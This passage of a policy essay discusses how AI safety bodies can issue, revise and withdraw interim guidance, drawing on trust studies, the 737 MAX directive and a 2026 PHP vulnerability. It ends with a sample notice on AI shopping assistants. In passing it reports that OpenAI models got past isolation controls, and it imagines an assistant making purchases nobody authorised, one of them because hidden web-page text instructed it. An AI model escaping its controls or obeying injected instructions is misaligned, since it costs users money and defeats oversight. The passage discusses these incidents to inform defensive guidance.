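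A safety body that cannot give a defensible probability of harm from AI agents can still explain that a precaution is a small burden compared with the possible harm, and that it expects many firms to take the precaution without ever needing it. This explanation should reduce T, the trust lost through a needless warning, in the earlier rule for issuing or waiting.

Waiting for more certainty reduces false alarms but leads to missed or late warnings. American forecasters have raised their threshold for tornado warnings in recent years. Simmons explained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that they now issue fewer false alarms as a result, but miss more storms and give people less time to take cover. He still sees merit in the change because of the deaths associated with false alarms.

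Missed events can damage trust too. In a 2015 survey study of tornado warnings, Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate, whether through false alarms or missed storms, trusted the National Weather Service less. This is the main weakness in the argument for waiting until sure, because an issuer that stays silent avoids reversals but can be blamed for harm it did not warn about. Advice can also prove wrong after a long wait, as British ministers' advice on beef did.

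### Being wrong, and being wrong badly

A body that reverses its advice may also have been too confident, hidden what it knew or failed to explain the change, and opponents may have used the reversal against it. If these problems cause most of the loss of trust, the remedy is to fix them rather than to delay the advice.

An error damages trust more when the source sounded certain. In two experiments published in 2007, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in a mock trial. A confident witness was more credible at first, but when a detail turned out to be wrong, the witness who had been sure of it lost more credibility than one who had expressed doubt, and could end up less credible overall. Similarly, in Eleonore Batteux and colleagues' vaccine experiment, conflicting news did more damage after an announcement that expressed certainty than after one that expressed uncertainty.

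In five studies with 2,034 people, participants generally trusted scientists more when the scientists seemed ready to admit the limits of their knowledge (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*). However, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of admitting uncertainty varies with whether the evidence fits what people already believe.

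Explaining beforehand why advice may change can prevent much of the loss of trust, at least for a short time. Gretton and colleagues gave some participants a 98-word message before they read about the advice. It explained that better evidence may replace today's best evidence, so a health authority that always follows the evidence will have to change its recommendations. Among these participants, trust was about the same whether they then read that the advice had changed (5.08) or stayed consistent (4.98).

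Among people who then read about consistent advice, however, the forewarning lowered the authorities' rating for expertise from 5.30 to 5.01. Issuers should therefore reserve it for advice they expect to change. The message also came from researchers, and people might dismiss the same words from an official as an excuse.

Media coverage of an error also affects trust. *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science* describes an experiment with 4,497 people, in which reports that science was broken did more widespread damage to trust than reports that scientists were investigating a problem. An issuer that announces its own error and what it is doing about it is more likely to get the second kind of report.

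Few studies can tell these causes apart. Polls like Pew's are the weakest, because people may not know why they lost trust. A Republican who distrusts the CDC because Trump does may sincerely blame the changing advice. *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust* (Mainous, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used a national survey of 5,842 Americans to examine whether people who see experts as divided trust them less. Even a strong association would not show whether the perceived conflict caused the distrust or the distrust made people notice conflict. Experiments with random assignment do much better, although each leaves some questions unanswered.

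| Possible cause of lost trust | Comparison that tests it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Being wrong | A good or poor record of predictions (Wingen and colleagues) | Whether the wrong predictions also sounded overconfident |
| Overconfidence | The same error, stated with certainty or doubt (Tenney and colleagues) | Whether readers judge agencies as they judge witnesses |
| Concealment | Vague or open vaccine information (Petersen and colleagues) | What the discovery of a cover-up would cost |
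| Failure to explain | Changed advice with or without forewarning (Gretton and colleagues) | Whether an issuer's own explanation works, or one given afterwards |
| Political conflict | Criticism from either party (Kreps and Kriner) | The effect of months of attacks |

Repeated surveys such as Hamilton and Safford's can track trust over months, and comparing groups that saw the same reversal helps isolate the effect of politics. Neither method can separate the effect of a reversal from that of the attacks it provokes. Researchers would have to vary the error, the wording, the explanation and the political reaction independently, and follow up with the same people weeks later, to do that.

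### Firms and security staff

These studies looked at voters, but the first readers of AI guidance are mostly firms and their security staff. A fall in trust will probably reduce their compliance less than the public's, because reading advice is part of their job, they can test recommendations on their own systems, and a contract or an insurer may require them to follow the guidance.

Reversals may annoy firms more than they annoy the public. Someone who stops wearing a mask loses almost nothing, while a firm that bought monitoring software on an agency's advice cannot get its money back. Gretton and colleagues tested only changes towards more caution or higher risk, and they point out that people might forgive a relaxation of advice more easily. That may well be true when the advice cost little to follow, but a firm is unlikely to forgive a wasted purchase so easily.

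Professionals can also tire of correct warnings. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how American primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patients' records. Each additional reminder in a consultation made the clinicians about 30 per cent less likely to accept one. A software reminder is not much like considered guidance, but security staff deal with automatic alerts all day and have to fit an agency's advice in among them. A safety body that issues a new warning after every incident could lose their attention even if all its warnings are correct.

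Opinion polls on AI measure something broader than trust in safety bodies. In a Pew report of April 2025, 62 per cent of American adults and 53 per cent of AI experts had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. Those answers may reflect doubts about Congress, and they do not show whether a security manager would act on advice from NIST or the NCSC. An agency could learn more by sending its advice to every firm on its mailing list, warning half of them that the advice is likely to change, and then checking how many firms in each group follow the next revision.

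## How far the health methods carry over to AI

Health agencies developed rapid reviews, graded labels and living guidelines for doctors and patients facing a disease. An AI agent is a commercial product that its maker can change overnight, and some of the people who would misuse it read safety advice. The case for using the health methods on AI anyway depends on five premises:

1. Decisive evidence will arrive.
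2. The thing the advice is about will stay the same long enough for that evidence to be useful.
3. The issuer can see the evidence.
4. Publishing the advice does not change the hazard.
5. Readers can act on fine gradations of certainty and strength.

All five are doubtful for AI, although medicine does not fully satisfy them either.

### Evidence about a moving target

In the spring of 2020, doctors could expect large trials to show within months whether hydroxychloroquine worked. A safety body that waits for an equivalent study of AI agents may find that nobody is running one. Some harms are also too rare or too dangerous to study by experiment.

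Health officials have often acted on patterns before anyone understood the cause. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, cites John Snow, who traced disease to contaminated water without knowing about the bacterium, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists understood the molecular mechanism. He proposes recording experts' exchanges with AI systems in eight standard fields, such as the task, the system's conclusion and whether the expert overrode it. Institutions could then compare thousands of routine cases, whereas incident databases contain only failures that somebody noticed and reported. The proposal is largely untested, and it relies on a language model to score the exchanges, which may share the faults of the systems it assesses.

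AI also has an advantage over medicine, because experiments can be very quick. A company that runs a million agents could require human approval for a random half of them and compare the results within a week. But few companies have a reason to run such experiments and publish the results.

Rapid changes in the models are a more serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later security researchers were using GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 28 September 2026 AISI had published its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI skipped no numbers, it released a new version about every two months. If a safety body began a three-week rapid review when a version was released, and then took the 29 days that NICE needed on average to publish a change, its advice would appear after 50 days, shortly before the next version.

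Viruses also change quickly enough to make advice outdated. CDC told vaccinated people they could take off their masks, then reversed that advice 75 days later because of the Delta variant. For AI, the best approach is to base advice on what an agent can access rather than on how a particular model behaves. An agent without a bank card cannot spend money, whichever model runs it. Such advice should outlast several model versions, but it still needs checking, because in July OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them.

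### Evidence in the developers' hands

Developers control most of the evidence about their models, and new reporting laws help only a little. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both laws concern severe incidents, and a retailer whose agent orders the wrong stock does not have to tell either state. Neither law requires anyone to share the reports with the NCSC in London. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

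Medicine once had much the same problem, because drug companies could leave unfavourable trials unpublished. Some still do, but journals and governments made this harder by requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Governments can therefore create access to evidence. Until they do, a safety body can ask other organisations for data. Banks have records of disputed payments, insurers have records of claims, and firms have logs from their own AI agents. These sources will probably be more useful for estimating how often agents fail than for explaining why.

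### Advice that informs attackers

Unlike a virus, a criminal can read safety guidance and take advantage of it. This became an urgent problem in October 2026 for the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind around 70 per cent of websites. In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, had found a way to take over machines running PHP. A small group kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while it prepared a fix that changed about 200 files (Pearlman, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

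News of the PHP vulnerabilities leaked one day before the planned announcement, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). Calif also published a video of its working attack by mistake. The patches came out on 21 October, and the PHP Foundation told users it was "imperative that you update now" (*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

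Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners, because a patch reveals which lines of code have changed and therefore where the weakness was. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attacks began shortly after the release. A week later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries. Security staff still disagree about the scale of the danger, and in December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

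Secrecy had not kept the flaw from attackers, so publishing nothing was not clearly safer. The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, before both the leak and the patches. The silence had also lasted too long. Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation knew about one of the flaws in 2024, but work on it stalled for months. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the October fix was incomplete and the maintainers had to repair it in November.

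The risk depends on what the advice reveals. Quoting the exact text that tricks an agent into paying would give thieves a method, but advising people to approve payments themselves before their agent makes them would reveal almost nothing useful. A safety body can publish that precaution at once and send the text privately to developers. It should also have a fuller public statement ready in case the text becomes public.

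### Gradations and settings

A doctor can weigh conditional advice with each patient, but a firm usually chooses a setting once, and its agent then applies it to thousands of tasks. The manager who chooses the setting, like the one at the letting agency, mainly needs to know whether to turn it on.

Software can, however, apply graded rules that people would find tedious. A firm could let an agent spend up to £20 without approval, require approval for payments up to £500 and block anything larger. The company that sells the agent can study the evidence and build in those levels, so the office manager only has to pick one. Finely graded guidance is therefore useful to product designers, but most other readers need a single instruction.

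### Aviation's emergency directives

Aviation regulators have long responded to dangerous aircraft faults by sending owners a single instruction. This *airworthiness directive* is a binding order to act by a fixed date. In an emergency, regulators can skip public consultation and mark the order as interim action.

| | Living guideline in medicine | Emergency directive in aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Any doctor who treats the condition | Owners and operators of one type of aircraft |
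| Force | Usually voluntary | Binding |
| Wording | Graded by certainty and strength | One required action and a deadline |
| Knowledge of who is affected | Poor | Good, because owners register aircraft |

The model has a mixed record on the Boeing 737 MAX, although it looks attractive for AI agents. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received an analysis of the flight data on 4 November and decided the next day that it had to act urgently, according to FAA (2021). The data pointed to MCAS, flight software that could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor.

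On 7 November, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018) gave airlines three days to add a procedure to the flight manual. If an aircraft pitched down in this way, its pilots had to switch off the motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail and leave it off for the rest of the flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) estimated that changing the manual would cost $85 per aircraft.

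The FAA acted nine days after the crash, with a clear instruction that took little effort to carry out. But the directive did not name MCAS, and it was vague about what would follow: "If final action is later identified, we might consider further rulemaking then." It set no review date, expiry date or update trigger.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA staff estimated on 3 December that, even with the directive in force, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life unless Boeing corrected the software. They assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and expected a correction by July 2019.

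The risk over those few months may have looked tolerable. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 × 30) is about one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If roughly 400 aircraft flew for eight months, the chance of a crash would be about 3 per cent. But this figure depends heavily on how many pilots are assumed to react properly. If 1 in 10 failed to, the chance would be about one in four.

The FAA had little basis for the assumption. It concluded that an average crew could regain control because the crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had done so, although the next crew had not. Boeing had better evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault, a delay he considered "catastrophic". FAA guidance indicates that pilots should react in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about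 this test. Even a regulator with legal powers can therefore lack the most important evidence if the manufacturer does not share it.

On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the pilots did switch off the motor but then could not adjust the tail by hand. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. The FAA waited until 13 March, when satellite data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. The first raw data had been too vague to compare with data from the Lion Air crash, according to an official review that Phelps describes in *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*.

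Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA later in 2019, defended its decision not to ground the aircraft in December. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. Dickson also told Congress that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. Grounding a fleet is a very expensive response to an uncertain estimate. But Dickson later wrote that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already determined that the permanent solution was a design change, so it knew the pilots' procedure was a stopgap.

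The directive was probably reasonable on the evidence the FAA had in November, but leaving it unchanged became hard to defend in December. An expiry date might have helped. In late November a Boeing official told pilots that the correction would take perhaps six weeks. By the time of the second crash, the target was 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). If the directive had expired in mid-January, the FAA would have had to renew it publicly when it already had the December estimate and Boeing was late. The FAA might have renewed it anyway. In November 2020 it issued the final replacement, which required new software, revised procedures and wiring changes (FAA, 2020).

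AI safety bodies could copy the speed and single instruction of the FAA's directive. They should add the review date, expiry date and triggers that the FAA left out.

### A notice on shopping assistants

Suppose that in January 2027 a safety body receives three reports about AI shopping assistants that can pay with their users' bank cards. One bought a £240 coffee machine when its user had only asked it to compare prices. Another ordered the same sofa twice. The third bought a warranty because hidden text on a web page instructed it to. Nobody knows how many purchases such assistants make without trouble. The body could publish this notice:

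| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Interim advice on AI shopping assistants that can pay. Version 1.0, 11 January 2027. |
| Scope | This advice is for anyone whose AI assistant can pay for goods or services. It applies to all makes and versions. It does not cover assistants that only suggest products. |
| Advice | Consider setting your assistant to ask you before each purchase. If that is impractical, set a low spending limit. |
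| Certainty | Very low. We know of three unauthorised purchases, but not how many purchases assistants make in total. |
| Strength | Conditional. We think most people would want this setting, but some have good reasons not to use it, for example because they find frequent prompts difficult. |
| Reasons | Answering a prompt takes a few seconds and could prevent an expensive mistake. In one case a web page misled the assistant. We have sent the details to the companies that make assistants and will publish them once the companies have fixed the problem. |
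| Triggers | We will strengthen this advice if more than 1 in 500 purchases made without a prompt are unauthorised. We will withdraw it if the rate is clearly below 1 in 5,000. We will review it within two weeks if an assistant gets around the prompt or a new version can pay in a new way. |
| Review date | 8 March 2027. We will publish the result even if nothing changes. |
| Expiry date | 12 July 2027, unless we renew the advice. We will announce our decision by 14 June. If companies do not send us figures, we will normally renew it. |
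| Change log | Version 1.0, 11 January 2027: first version. |

The advice is only conditional because the evidence is very weak and people can usually recover from an unwanted purchase, so none of GRADE's exceptions for strong advice applies. The two limits are based on a rough calculation. If answering a prompt takes ten seconds and people value their time at £12 an hour, each prompt costs them about 3.3p. If an unauthorised purchase costs £40 in money and trouble, and the prompt prevents it, prompts are worthwhile when more than about 1 purchase in 1,200 would go wrong (£0.033 ÷ £40). The body set one limit well above that rate and the other well below it, so that a small change in the data would not reverse the advice.

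After publication, one company agrees to turn the prompt on for a random half of its users and share the results. In the first future, the hazard proves real. Of 96,000 purchases without a prompt, 412 were unauthorised, compared with 9 of 88,000 with one. On 8 March the body publishes this update:

> Version 2.0 (8 March 2027) replaces version 1.0. We now strongly recommend setting your assistant to ask you before each purchase, which in January we only suggested you consider. If you have already turned this prompt on, you do not need to do anything. In a trial covering 184,000 purchases, about 1 in 230 was unauthorised when the assistant did not ask first, compared with about 1 in 9,800 when it did. We have added these results and raised the recommendation from conditional to strong. We have also raised our certainty from very low to moderate, but no higher, because only one company's assistant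 took part. The scope is unchanged. We will review this advice on 10 May, or sooner if an assistant gets around the prompt. It expires on 13 September 2027 unless we renew it.

In the second future, only 6 of 90,000 purchases without a prompt were unauthorised, or 1 in 15,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 6,900, which is still below the limit for withdrawal. The body publishes a different update:

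> Version 2.0 of this guidance, issued on 8 March 2027, withdraws version 1.0. We no longer suggest that you set your assistant to ask before each purchase, but you can keep the setting on if you like it. In January we had three reports and did not know how common the problem was. We have now seen figures for 90,000 purchases made without a prompt, and 6 of them were unauthorised. In January we said we would withdraw the advice if the rate was clearly below 1 in 5,000, and it is. Our certainty is moderate because the figures come from one company and cover only versions in use before 28 February. We will look at this again if banks report a rise in disputed payments or a new version can pay in a new way.

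The withdrawal should only slightly reduce trust in the body, since it had published the condition in advance and users had lost only a few seconds per purchase. It is still the riskier of the two updates, because people who turned off the prompt will be exposed if the next version of the assistant is easier to trick, while keeping an unnecessary prompt would only annoy them.

The companies might also send no figures. If the advice then lapsed in July, a company that disliked the prompt could end the advice by withholding its figures, so the notice makes renewal the normal response to missing data. Meanwhile, the body could ask banks how many customers dispute payments that an assistant made, although some customers will not notice a small purchase and others will dispute one they forgot they had approved.
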